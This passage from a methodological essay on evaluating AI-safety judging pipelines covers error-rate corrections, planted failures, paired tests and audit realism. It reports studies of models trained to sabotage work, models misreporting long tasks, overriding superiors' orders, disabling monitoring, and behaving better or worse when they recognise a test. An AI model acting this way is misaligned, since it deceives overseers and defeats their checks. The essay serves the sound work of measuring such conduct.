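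The correction also magnifies any error in the figures that go into it. If a judge flags 30% of failures and 20% of clean runs, the denominator is only 10 percentage points, so a one-point error in the flagged share becomes a ten-point error in the result.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Noisy but Valid* how much this matters when a team wants to show that a model's failure rate is below a limit. Suppose the limit is 15%. With the new pipeline's error rates, a model exactly at the limit would have about 11% of its runs flagged. To keep the risk of wrongly approving such a model to 5%, the team has to set its cut-off below 11%, and how far below depends on how precisely it knows the error rates. If the team measured them on 100 known failures and 900 clean runs, separate from the runs being judged, the paper's formula gives a cut-off of 8.9%, and a model with 7.8% of its runs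 flagged would pass. If the team used only 20 failures and 200 clean runs, the cut-off would be 7.7%, and the same model would not pass.

Measuring the error rates can also take more human work than it saves. Choi and colleagues had each of eight models judge the answers of the other seven, giving 56 pairs. They compared using human labels to check a random sample of answers directly with using them to measure the judge's error rates and apply the correction. The judge reduced the number of labels needed in only 6 of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. The comparisons also understate the work the judge requires, because they leave out finding enough right and wrong answers to measure its error rates.

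An accurate judge didn't always reduce the number of human labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. When most answers are right, a judge can be accurate by accepting nearly everything, and its verdicts are then of little use for estimating how many answers are wrong.

### When the error rates change

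Lee and colleagues state that the correction stays unbiased when the runs being judged differ from the runs used to measure the judge. Because the formula uses separate rates for the judge's accuracy on failures and on clean runs, this is true if only the model's failure rate differs, but not if the failures become harder to spot.

Suppose the next model in the running example fails in 15% of runs instead of 10%, but its failures are subtler, so the new pipeline detects only 40% of them. The pipeline flags 7.2% of runs, and correcting that figure with the old error rates gives an estimated failure rate of 9.1%. The team therefore reports a small improvement even though the true failure rate rose by half.

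Ameur and colleagues derive the size of this error. If *f* is the new model's true failure rate,

bias = [*f* × (change in detection rate) + (1 − *f*) × (change in false-alarm rate)] ÷ (old detection rate − old false-alarm rate)

In the example, this is 0.15 × (−0.25) ÷ 0.636, or −5.9 percentage points, exactly the gap between 15% and 9.1%.

Shifts of this size may well happen. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-browsing runs that experts have labelled as successes or failures. Three AI judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Ameur and colleagues didn't rerun the analysis and warn that length alone may not explain the drop. Still, models differ in how long they take, so a correction measured on one may not fit another. In their own partly simulated benchmark of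 four agents, the correction was wrong by up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked all four correctly in 250 attempts.

One fix is to measure the judge's error rates separately for each kind of run, but this takes many labels. When Ameur and colleagues divided runs into 48 kinds by length, type of task and use of tools, 600 human labels gave usable error rates for kinds covering only 21% of the runs they wanted to judge, and 4,800 labels raised this only to 80%.

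They recommend a random human audit of each agent's runs instead. The evaluator starts from a prediction for every run, which can be the pipeline's verdict, and corrects it using the audited runs, each weighted by the number of runs it represents. In the running example, the pipeline predicts 78 failures. The audit removes 13 false alarms and adds the 15 dropped failures and about 21 more from runs that were never flagged, for a total of 101. A poor pipeline makes the estimate less precise, but the method still works because the audit measures the pipeline's errors on the runs being evaluated. In the benchmark of four agents, such audits kept the bias below 0.3 percentage points.

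### Planting known failures

If failures are very rare, a random sample of passed runs may not contain any, so a team can plant some. It edits clean transcripts to show the bad conduct, or instructs a model to misbehave, then mixes these runs with the ordinary ones and counts how many the pipeline catches. If it plants 50 failures and the pipeline flags 40, the detection rate for planted failures is 80%. The team must remove the planted runs before calculating the tested model's failure rate.

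Planting failures is informative only if they are as hard to find as real ones. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of medical notes, each with one sound note and one containing a single known error. When they tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, a panel of models approved only 71 of 126 attempts. In most of the rejected attempts, the fact survived elsewhere in the note or the text no longer read naturally. The errors that are easiest to plant cleanly may therefore be unusual ones.

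Detection also depended heavily on the type of error. Eight judge designs rated the flawed note below its error-free version in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, but in only 50% to 63% when it was a missing fact. Guessing would give 50%. A team can therefore substantially raise or lower its measured detection rate by choosing which errors to plant. Suppose a judge catches 90% of altered facts and 30% of missing ones. A team that plants equal numbers of each will measure a detection rate of 60%, but the judge will catch only 42% of real errors if 80% of those are missing facts.

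Fox and colleagues also tried their judges on real notes from commercial products, and none of the flagging thresholds set on the planted errors carried over. Planted failures are more dependable for detecting when a pipeline gets worse. If it caught 40 of 50 last month and catches 25 of the same 50 today, something has broken. Planted failures can also test whether human reviewers are skimming.

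### Estimating misses from overlap

When two stages examine the same cases independently, the overlap between their catches suggests how many failures both missed. In the overlap example from "Counting each failure once", stage A found 60 true failures, stage B found 50, and 35 were the same. B therefore caught 35 of A's 60, or 58%. If B catches 58% of all failures, and its catches number 50, there must be about 86 failures in total:

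60 × 50 ÷ 35 = 86

The two stages found 75 distinct failures between them, and by a capture-recapture estimate, about 11 more escaped both. Ecologists use this method to estimate fish populations by marking the fish from one catch and counting how many of them turn up in the next.

The method needs a reliable way to match cases. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) includes a task in which an AI agent must estimate how many distinct documents several sources hold between them. The agent named capture-recapture as its method but never used the document fingerprints it had downloaded, which would have shown the overlap. Its estimate was about a tenth of the true count of 1,505. In an evaluation, cases can be matched using the ledger's run identifiers. The counts should include only confirmed failures, because false alarms that the stages don't share would inflate the estimate.

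This method doesn't work for the new pipeline in the running example, because its two judges never flag the same run. To use it, the team would have to send some of the runs the first judge flagged through the follow-up stage as well.

A worse problem is that two stages tend to miss the same cases. If another 40 failures were too subtle for either A or B to catch, the three counts would stay the same and the estimate would still be 86, though the true total would be 126. The estimate is also too low in the FDA's example. The new test found 44 people with the condition and the old test found 40, with 39 found by both. The formula gives 44 × 40 ÷ 39, or about 45 people. The two tests together had found 45, so the estimate implies that they missed nobody, but they had missed six.

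AI judges are also likely to share blind spots. When all nine judges in Kohli's panel gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. An overlap estimate is therefore best read as a minimum for the number of misses, provided the counts contain no false alarms and the stages don't specialise in different kinds of failure. Stages that specialise overlap less, which makes the estimate too high.

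With three judges, a team can in theory estimate both the failure rate and each judge's error rates from the pattern of their verdicts, without human labels. But this also assumes the judges err independently. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, the estimate's average error rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as the judges' mistakes became more closely linked. With human checks on a random 10% of runs, the average error stayed at or below one point throughout.

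## Comparing the old pipeline with the new one

To compare two pipelines fairly, a team freezes both, runs them on the same fresh cases and checks only their final verdicts against the same reference.

Freezing covers everything that can change a verdict: model versions, judge prompts, cut-offs, the retry policy and, easily forgotten, the treatment of cases that a judge can't score. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, report that most tools for automated attacks on AI models record an attempt that the scorer can't evaluate as a failed attack, and they confirmed this in the widely used PyRIT. They expect an unusually large share of these attempts to be successful attacks, since a provider's filter is most likely to block a response when the attack is working. If the new pipeline rescores such cases and the old one counts them as passes, part of the difference in their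 results comes from that rule rather than the added stage.

A team that wants to know how much better its new judges are needs fresh cases, which nobody used to design either pipeline. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, used 859 human-labelled responses to compare candidate judges and select a panel. That is a sensible way to choose judges, but the selected panel will probably score better on those responses than on new ones, because some of its lead was luck. The responses also came from only 15 prompts and didn't include two attacks that the benchmark added later.

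### Better discrimination or more flags?

A new pipeline can catch more failures because it is better at telling failures from clean runs, or because it flags runs more readily. For a judge that gives scores, each cut-off produces a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. Plotting these pairs, with false alarms on the horizontal axis and detection on the vertical, gives the judge's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A looser cut-off moves the judge up and to the right along its curve, whereas a better judge has a higher curve. A judge that flags at random has a diagonal curve, because it flags failures and clean runs at the same rate.

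Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, started from 193 correct runs of AI agents working with medical records, made 416 copies with one planted error each, and had six judges look for the errors. The judge gpt-oss 120B detected 96% of the faulty runs with a false-alarm rate of 14%, while Qwen3 32B detected 89% with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Despite the difference in detection rates, the area under the curve, which summarizes how well a judge ranks faulty runs above clean ones, was 0.93 for both. Replacing Qwen3 32B with gpt-oss 120B might therefore achieve little more than loosening Qwen's cut-off. Two curves with the same area can have different shapes, though, so the team should compare the judges at the false-alarm rate it intends to use.

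Some judges in the same study saw only the agent's final answer. They flagged 56% of the correct runs, and flagged faulty runs no more often. Their detection rate was above 50%, but they had no ability to discriminate. Ghafouri's main measure exposes this by pairing each faulty run with its correct original:

discrimination = (pairs with only the faulty run flagged − pairs with only the correct run flagged) ÷ number of pairs

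In the running example, the follow-up stage raises detected failures from 60 to 80 and false alarms from 18 to 63. Suppose the team also loosens the old judge's cut-off, and the judge then catches 79 failures with 63 false alarms.

| Way of reaching 63 false alarms | True failures flagged (of 100) |
|---|---:|
| Flag some of the passed runs at random | 62 |
| Loosen the old judge's cut-off | 79 |
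| Add the follow-up stage | 80 |

The follow-up stage is much better than random flagging, but it finds only one more failure than the old judge could have found alone. The team used 922 extra judgements to find that additional failure.

The complete new pipeline does better in this comparison, with 65 detections and 13 false alarms. The old judge would need a stricter cut-off to get down to 13 false alarms, which would leave it with at most 60 detections. The new pipeline therefore gains at least five detections at the same false-alarm rate.

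The team should choose the matching cut-off on separate cases, because adjusting it on the test cases gives the old judge an unfair advantage. If a judge answers only yes or no, the team can ask it for a score instead, or run it several times and count how often it flags each case.

### The same budget

The old pipeline makes 1,000 judgements in the running example, and the new one makes 2,065 (1,000, then 922, then 143). With that budget, the old judge could score every run twice and average the scores, or the team could use a stronger judge. If one of these alternatives does as well as the new pipeline, the extra stages aren't responsible for the gain.

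Panels of judges often compare badly with the best single judge. Kohli's nine judges were 72.0% accurate by majority vote on one set of language questions, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other sets, the panel scored 77.7% and 88.7%, while the best judge scored 84.2% and 91.2%. The comparison is slightly unfair to the panel, because Kohli identified the best judge from the same answers, and a team wouldn't know in advance which one to pick. On the first set, the panel beat the average judge by about 4.5 points. But nine judges cost nine times as much as one, and a few hundred labelled cases would probably be enough to find a good single judge.

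A fair comparison also holds review time equal. In the running example, both final lists contain 78 runs, so people spend about the same time reading either. If the new list were twice as long, it would be fair to compare it with an equally long list of the runs the old judge scored highest.

### What combining stages does to the rates

Suppose two judges examine every case. They detect shares *d*₁ and *d*₂ of the true failures, and flag shares *f*₁ and *f*₂ of the clean runs. If a flag from either judge counts, a failure escapes only when both miss it:

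detection rate = 1 − (1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂)

false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)

Both rates rise. If a case needs flags from both judges, both rates fall:

detection rate = *d*₁ × *d*₂

false-alarm rate = *f*₁ × *f*₂

Cancer researchers call the first rule "believe the positive" and the second "believe the negative". A follow-up stage applies the first rule and a confirmation stage applies the second, but both save money by skipping cases that the earlier stage has already decided.

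These formulas assume that the judges' errors are independent given the truth. Among true failures, a miss by one judge must not make a miss by the other more likely, and the same must hold for false alarms among clean runs.

The detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate shows how much a flag tells the reader. Statisticians call it the positive likelihood ratio.

| | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Ratio |
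|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old pipeline | 60% | 2.0% | 30 |
| After the follow-up stage | 80% | 7.0% | 11 |
| After the confirmation stage | 65% | 1.4% | 45 |

The odds that a flag is correct equal this ratio times the odds that a run is a failure. With 100 failures and 900 clean runs, the odds before judging are 1 to 9. A ratio of 45 turns them into 5 to 1, which matches the 65 detections and 13 false alarms. The follow-up stage made each flag less informative, lowering the ratio to 11.4, but the confirmation stage more than made up for this. The confirmation stage keeps 81% of the true failures it receives and 21% of the false alarms, a ratio of 3.9, which brings the overall ratio to about 45 (11.4 × 3.9).

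Multiplying those rates doesn't require the errors to be independent, because the ledger measured the rates on the cases that reached the stage. A prediction that uses rates measured elsewhere has to assume independence.

Noumi and colleagues recommend confirmation stages based on a predicted gain in precision. They assume that 5% of 1,000 attacks succeed and that a crude scorer detects 90% of the successes with a false-alarm rate of 30%. The scorer flags 45 successful attacks and 285 failed ones, so its precision is 14%. An independent second judge with a detection rate of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 10% leaves about 38 successes and 29 false alarms, which raises precision to 57%. The only drawback they count is one extra model call per flag, but the second judge also discards about seven successful attacks that the scorer had caught.

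### When judges share blind spots

In another invented case, two judges each detect 80 of 100 true failures and wrongly flag 90 of 900 clean runs. If their errors are independent, they both miss four failures and both wrongly flag nine clean runs. If they instead come from the same model family, they might both miss 15 failures and both wrongly flag 70 clean runs.

| Rule | True failures flagged | Clean runs flagged | Ratio |
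|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One judge alone | 80 | 90 | 8 |
| Both must flag, independent errors | 64 | 9 | 64 |
| Both must flag, shared errors | 75 | 70 | 9.6 |
| Either may flag, independent errors | 96 | 171 | 5.1 |
| Either may flag, shared errors | 85 | 110 | 7.0 |

A team that measured each judge separately and multiplied the rates would expect a ratio of 64 when both must flag. The actual ratio would be 9.6, hardly better than with one judge, because the second judge repeats most of the first one's false alarms. The follow-up version also catches fewer failures than expected, 85 instead of 96.

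Breast cancer screening shows a similar gap. Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues (2010), in *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased when reporting the results*, modelled a trial in which women with a normal mammogram then had an MRI scan. In their model, mammography misses 31% of cancers and MRI misses 14%. If the misses were independent, about 4% of cancers would be missed by both, but the model uses 9% because 3 of the 33 cancers in the trial were missed by both. At 9%, MRI misses 29% of the cancers that mammography missed, about twice its overall rate, although three cases are too few for a precise estimate.

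The people running such a trial may not notice. In the model, only a tenth of the cancers that both tests miss are ever found, so Ringham and colleagues' formula would give the impression that MRI catches 96% of the cancers that reach it, when it actually catches 71%.

AI judges often make the same errors, as "Counting each failure once" showed, and choosing a second judge from another company may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different providers, compared with 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading judge and a small open-weight judge was only 0.07, but weaker judges also make more errors. A mixed panel of 11 was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges but was right on only 91.5% of pairs, while a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right on 93.3%.

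An earlier study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), supports the same conclusion. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing among the wrong answers at random would give 33%, although that baseline is too low if some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Sharing a developer raised agreement by about two points. Accuracy mattered more, with more accurate models agreeing more often on wrong answers. When models marked other models' answers, they overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer, which is another reason to look at each tested model separately.

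Sometimes every available judge misses the same kind of error. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a study of Chinese-language responses, all seven safety judges missed most of the unsafe responses written as acrostics, in which the first letters of the lines spell out a message. A follow-up stage using any of the seven would probably miss most of the acrostics the others had missed.

Adding a stage can help more when it works differently from the existing ones. Ghafouri combined a majority vote of the six judges, which detected 87% of the planted errors, with a rule-based checker, which detected 71%. Together they detected 97%, close to the 96% expected if their misses were independent. They tended to miss different errors. The vote caught all 60 wrong medical codes, while the checker caught none. The checker caught 70% of the reported values that contradicted the record, compared with 35%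 for the vote.

### Testing the net gain on paired cases

Both pipelines in the running example judge the same 100 true failures, so the team can compare them failure by failure.

| | New pipeline flags | New pipeline misses | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old pipeline flags | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Old pipeline misses | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

Only the 25 failures that one pipeline caught and the other missed help show which is better, since both pipelines caught another 50 and both missed the remaining 25. The new pipeline caught 15 of those 25, and the old one caught 10. If the pipelines were equally good, each of the 25 would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin flip, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 10 would occur 42% of the time (exact McNemar test, *p* = 0.42). The 95% confidence interval for the change in the detection rate runs from about −5 to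 +15 percentage points.

The false alarms need the same test. If four of the new pipeline's 13 false alarms were also false alarms under the old one, then 14 clean runs were flagged only by the old pipeline and nine only by the new one, which gives *p* = 0.40. The new pipeline made fewer errors of both kinds on these 1,000 runs, but these results don't establish whether it would do so on the next 1,000.

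The result also depends on how many of the old catches the new pipeline kept. If it had kept all 60 and added five, the split would be 5 to 0 and *p* would be 0.06.

Settling the question would take much more data. With four times as many failures in the same proportions, the split would be 60 to 40, and *p* would still be 0.057. For an 80% chance of reaching *p* < 0.05, the team needs about 800 true failures, or 8,000 runs at the current failure rate. It needs more if many runs share a scenario.

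Human review is a smaller problem, because reviewers only have to read the 48 runs on which the final verdicts differ (25 failures and 23 clean runs). Reading them gives the net number of catches gained and false alarms removed. Estimating either pipeline's detection rate still requires the random samples described in "Estimating what the pipeline missed". Reviewers should again work without seeing the verdicts.

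The team should also run the old pipeline twice and compare the results. When Ghafouri repeated a tenth of the judgements, 6.6% of the verdicts changed. Some of the 25 differences between the old and new pipelines may likewise be random variation.

The ten catches lost in the new pipeline matter even if the net gain is real. If eight of them are runs in which the model disabled its own monitoring, and the 15 new catches are mostly cases of mild flattery, the new pipeline is worse for most purposes. A developer may also have relied on the old pipeline to catch a particular failure and removed other safeguards against it.

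### Removing one stage at a time

The paired table shows where the losses come from. The confirmation stage dropped 15 true failures, ten of them old catches and five that the follow-up stage had just found. With the ledger, the team can work out what would happen without each added stage:

| Pipeline | True failures flagged | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| First judge alone (the old pipeline) | 60 | 18 |
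| First judge and follow-up stage | 80 | 63 |
| First judge and confirmation stage | 50 | 4 |
| All three | 65 | 13 |
| All three, but confirming only the follow-up stage's flags | 75 | 27 |

Without the follow-up stage, the ratio of detection to false alarms would be 113, the best in the table. A ratio that high means that flags are trustworthy, but the pipeline would still miss half of the failures.

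The last row shows a redesign based on the losses, in which the first judge's flags skip confirmation. This version keeps all 60 old catches and adds 15, but it raises nine more false alarms than the old pipeline. A team that minds misses more than false alarms might prefer it. But the team found this design by studying these runs, so it would have to test the design on new ones.

The team could also replace the follow-up stage by loosening the old judge's cut-off. With the looser cut-off, it flags 79 failures and 63 clean runs. If the confirmation stage kept the same shares of those as it does now, the pipeline would end with about 64 detections and 13 false alarms, so dropping the follow-up stage would lose about one detection. This is only an estimate, because the confirmation stage hasn't been tested on the extra runs flagged by the looser cut-off.

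The ledger can't show what would happen without the first judge, because the follow-up stage never processed the 78 runs that the first judge flagged. To find out, the team would have to put those runs through the follow-up stage.

### Clean controls and Anthropic's saboteur audit

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues), a test of the audit it runs before releasing a model. The researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They didn't train them to hide the sabotage. Two benign versions served as controls. Petri audited all five, producing about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor who didn't know which versions were which then had two hours to classify the models.

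The auditor classified all five correctly, giving each saboteur more than a 97% chance of being one and each benign model less than 50%.

Without the human stage, Petri's summary reports and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. The scores for individual transcripts nearly always flagged the sabotage by the other two, but averaging over so many transcripts hid it. The auditor caught both by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Two extra catches and no losses give *p* = 0.5 on the paired test, so the count alone proves little. But the auditor found transcripts in which the models plainly committed sabotage, and that evidence doesn't depend on the number of models.

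Clean controls are necessary because an auditor who called every model a saboteur would also catch all three saboteurs. The controls should look suspicious enough to be a real test. These did, since both benign models behaved worse than the released Sonnet 4.5 and one gave a misleading report when acting as a monitor. Treutlein and colleagues note that the software alone would have succeeded if it had compared the saboteurs with the released model, because all three scored clearly worse. But both benign models did too, and a rule that flagged any model with such scores would also have raised false alarms on both controls.

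Still, two benign models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. An auditor who wrongly flags half of all benign models would clear two in a row a quarter of the time. The 95% Wilson interval for zero false alarms in two models runs from 0% to 66%, and bringing the upper end below 10% would take about 35 benign models without a false alarm. The interval for the detection rate, with three catches out of three, runs from 44% to 100% and applies only to models that don't hide their sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that models that conceal their sabotage, or behave well when they notice a test, would be harder to catch.

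The pipeline under test also shouldn't help select its own controls. In Ghafouri's experiment, a run counted as clean only if the rule-based checker had passed it, so the checker couldn't raise a false alarm on any clean run. The false-alarm rate that accompanies the 97% detection rate for checker and judges together therefore excludes false alarms from the checker. Other data in the study suggest these are rare. The checker flagged only nine (1.5%) of the 587 ordinary runs that the benchmark's own grader had accepted. In those nine, the agent had made the right decision without looking up the laboratory result that justified it, so they may not be false alarms.

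### Choosing a verdict

The team should look for relocated errors first, because the other verdicts depend on complete counts.

| Verdict | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Relocated | An error disappears from one stage's figures, but the ledger shows it again at a later stage, as another type of error, or among discarded, errored or unreadable cases |
| Unresolved | The paired difference could easily be chance, there are too few clean controls, or nobody has checked the runs on which the pipelines disagree |
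| Traded | One final error rate falls and the other rises by more than chance would explain, and the old pipeline with a different cut-off does about as well |
| Improved | On fresh cases, one final error rate falls by more than chance would explain and there is good evidence that the other hasn't risen; the gain survives a matched false-alarm rate and an equal budget |

If one error rate rises but the new pipeline still misses clearly fewer cases than the old one at the same false-alarm rate, the new pipeline discriminates better. The team can then choose a new cut-off that gives fewer misses than the old pipeline without more false alarms.

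In the running example, the follow-up stage finds 20 more failures, but this is a trade for more false alarms, since a looser cut-off would have found 19 of them with as many false alarms. Five of the 20 are also relocated errors, because the confirmation stage discards them and they end as misses. The team needs more failures to test on before it can tell whether the new pipeline as a whole is better.

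## When an added stage changes what the tested model does

The comparisons so far judge the same runs twice, which works if the new stages only read finished transcripts. Other stages change the messages that the tested model receives. Stored transcripts then contain replies to messages that the new pipeline would never have sent, so the team has to run the model again. The new runs may contain a different number of true failures.

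Suppose we add such a stage to the new pipeline in the running example and, on 1,000 new runs, it detects 52 true failures instead of 65. Either the model failed less often or the pipeline missed more, and we can use the random samples from "Estimating what the pipeline missed" to find out which. But if the model did fail less often, we can't tell from the samples whether it behaved better or had fewer chances to behave badly.

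### Petri 2.0's realism experiment

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. In Petri 2.0, Anthropic made two changes so that audits would look less like tests. It added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages before the tested model sees it and sends implausible ones back to be rewritten. It also revised the existing scenarios by hand, adding specific names and places, cutting wording that implied a lack of oversight, and making the opportunities for bad conduct subtler and later.

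Anthropic tested the changes on ten models, with two auditors (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1) and three judges (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1). Claude models became much less likely to state that they were in a test:

| Change | Median relative fall in stated test awareness, Claude models |
|---|---:|
| Edited scenarios only | 21.7% |
| Classifier only | 37.2% |
| Both | 47.3% |

If each change worked equally well with or without the other, together they would produce a fall of about 51% (1 − 0.783 × 0.628). The actual figure is close, so the changes seem to remove mostly different clues, although medians don't combine exactly this way.

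Rates of bad conduct stayed broadly similar for most models, but several showed less unprompted initiative, meaning drastic steps that nobody had asked for, especially with both changes in place. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and found that the test itself was a likely cause of this apparent improvement. The opportunities to take such steps now came later, among mundane material, and some models missed or ignored them.

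Some clues that a scenario is a test can't be removed without removing the test itself. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in real use, so the task alone may make a model suspicious. Anthropic tried to keep the clues that came from the task and remove the avoidable ones, like inconsistent tool results. It acknowledges that the boundary between the two is unclear and that the classifier sometimes intervenes too much or too little.

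### Did the model notice the opportunity?

A model that overlooks an unprotected password hasn't shown that it would leave the password alone if it noticed it. The ledger therefore needs a column for what happened to the opportunity in each run, including whether the model missed it or declined it.

In this invented extension of the running example, the team rewrites its scenarios and the number of true failures falls from 100 to 70. The table gives two ways this could happen.

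| | Old scenarios | New scenarios, weaker test | New scenarios, better conduct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Opportunity never arose | 50 | 200 | 50 |
| Arose, but the model didn't notice | 150 | 300 | 150 |
| Model noticed and behaved well | 700 | 430 | 730 |
| Model noticed and failed | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Failure rate, all runs | 10% | 7% | 7% |
| Failure rate, runs in which the model noticed | 12.5% | 14% | 8.8% |

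The overall failure rate is 7% in both new versions. Among runs where the model noticed the opportunity, the failure rate rises slightly in one version and falls by nearly a third in the other.

The team should report both rates, because the second is also biased. A model looking for a way around its restrictions is more likely to find a well-hidden one. Hiding the opportunities better can therefore raise the failure rate among the runs that remain, even if the model's tendencies haven't changed. The overall rate doesn't have this problem, but it predicts behaviour in real use only if opportunities are about as common and visible there as in the test. Petri's scenarios aren't built to match real use in this way, and Anthropic describes the share of scenarios that could elicit a given behaviour as largely arbitrary.

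It is also hard to record whether the model noticed the password. A model that mentions the password in its reasoning has noticed it, but one that opens the file and writes nothing about the password may also have noticed it. Counting mentions therefore gives a minimum for how often the model noticed. The team can also ask a copy of the model afterwards what the file contained, but a correct answer shows only that the model could find the password when asked, so this method gives something closer to a maximum.

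### More realistic audits, different failures

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) used much more computation on each of the auditor's messages. A copy of the tested model criticises the auditor's draft, the auditor revises it, and the copy chooses the version that looks more like real use. In the main setting, four drafts each go through two rounds of this process and are then compared in a knockout tournament.

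To measure realism, they showed a copy of the tested model an audit transcript next to a real one and asked which was more realistic. Audits that the model couldn't tell from real use would win half the time. These are the results for 149 scenarios:

| Tested model | Audits ranked as more realistic, before | After | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
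| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

The models could still usually tell the audits from real use. The audits also sometimes drifted from the scenarios they were supposed to test. For GPT-5.5, adherence fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. To see whether this explained GPT-5.5's better conduct, Ahlqvist and colleagues looked only at the 92 audits that had kept closely to their scenarios. Concerning behaviour fell by 0.42 points in those audits and by 0.43 overall, so drift doesn't seem to be the reason.

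But an audit can follow its scenario and still leave out the decisive moment. In one scenario, GPT-5.5 monitors emissions at a power station. In the original audit, it finds that the station has misreported its emissions, overrides its superiors' order to stand down, and alerts the regulator. In the realistic version, the station hasn't exceeded its permit, nobody orders GPT-5.5 to stand down, and the plant manager is reachable. GPT-5.5 raises one authorised alert and leaves the rest to management. Unlike the original, this version doesn't test whether the model will defy an order.

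Most of the GPT-5.5 transcripts with the largest falls were of this kind. In a few others, the model never reached the test. Only a few, in which the model showed genuine restraint under comparable temptation, are good evidence of better conduct.

Meanwhile, other failures became more common. These are the numbers of transcripts that scored at least 5 out of 10 for a type of failure:

| Type of failure | Tested model | Original audits | Realistic audits |
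|---|---|---:|---:|
| Unprompted initiative | GPT-5.5 | 13 | 5 |
| Going along with requests that look legitimate | Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 19 |
| | Opus 4.8 | 3 | 6 |
| Misreporting and related lapses in long tasks | Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 17 |
| | Opus 4.8 | 5 | 14 |

The rise in the second type looks like a real discovery. Sonnet 4.6, acting as the shopping assistant for an illegal drug marketplace, refused a blunt request nine times. When the same marketplace looked like an ordinary online shop, the model searched for the drugs and ranked the sellers, and did not object until the next turn. The original audits had tested an obvious request, which the model refused.

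The rise in the third type is harder to interpret. The share of Opus 4.8's audits that reached the 30-turn limit rose from 6% to 46%, so the model had more chances to misreport its work. Longer audits can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5's were the longest and its misreporting didn't increase. Some of the new failures also involved breaking rules that only the realistic versions contained, such as a requirement that a manager review certain messages. The two judges disagreed sharply about this kind of rule-breaking. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 17 of Opus 4.8's realistic transcripts at 5 or higher, while Claude Opus 5 scored none above 4. People would need to read these transcripts before counting them as extra failures.

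Ahlqvist and colleagues also tried spending a similar amount of computation on longer audits, with 235 turns instead of 30, spread over several branches. The worst branch showed more concerning behaviour than the realistic audits, but it was less realistic. It was also selected as the worst of typically five to nine branches, which gave it an advantage over a single audit. Many of the selected branches had departed from the scenario. When the comparison included only branches that had kept to it, the difference for Sonnet 4.6 almost disappeared (0.36 compared with 0.35).

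### Does test awareness hide failures or cause them?

If models behave better when they suspect a test, more realistic tests should reveal more failures. Some experiments support this. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, added a note to each prompt saying the prompt was part of an evaluation. For almost all the models, stated awareness of being tested rose and bias fell. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, similarly reports that removing test awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it.

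Other evidence suggests that models may behave worse when they recognize an evaluation. The post *models may behave worse when eval aware* describes cases in which Google's Gemini took harmful actions while clearly reasoning that the scenario was simulated or fictional. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite another study of Gemini agents, in which measured sabotage fell almost to zero when the environments became more realistic and the prompts contained fewer nudges to misbehave. Because both changed, the drop may not be due to realism alone.

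These findings can all be right, because "this is a test" can mean two things. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (2026) distinguishes simulation awareness from evaluation awareness. A model with simulation awareness thinks that the servers or people in the scenario aren't real. It may see no harm in attacking them, so the test may overstate how often it would misbehave in real use. Most of the models investigated considered, in a majority of their runs, whether internet services were simulated. A model with evaluation awareness thinks that someone is checking its conduct and may hold back, so the test may understate how often it would misbehave. A single score for test awareness would therefore mix two beliefs that can push the failure rate in opposite directions.

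Stated awareness is also a poor guide to what a model has recognised. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared the statements of six open models with a signal in their internal activations that distinguishes test prompts from ordinary ones. The correlation was below 0.19 for every model. This may be partly because at least 93.9% of the outputs contained no stated awareness, which leaves little to correlate, and because the internal signal was an imperfect detector. Even so, if a new stage halves the number of remarks models make about being tested, the team can't conclude that it has halved their awareness, because the models may still recognise some tests without saying so.

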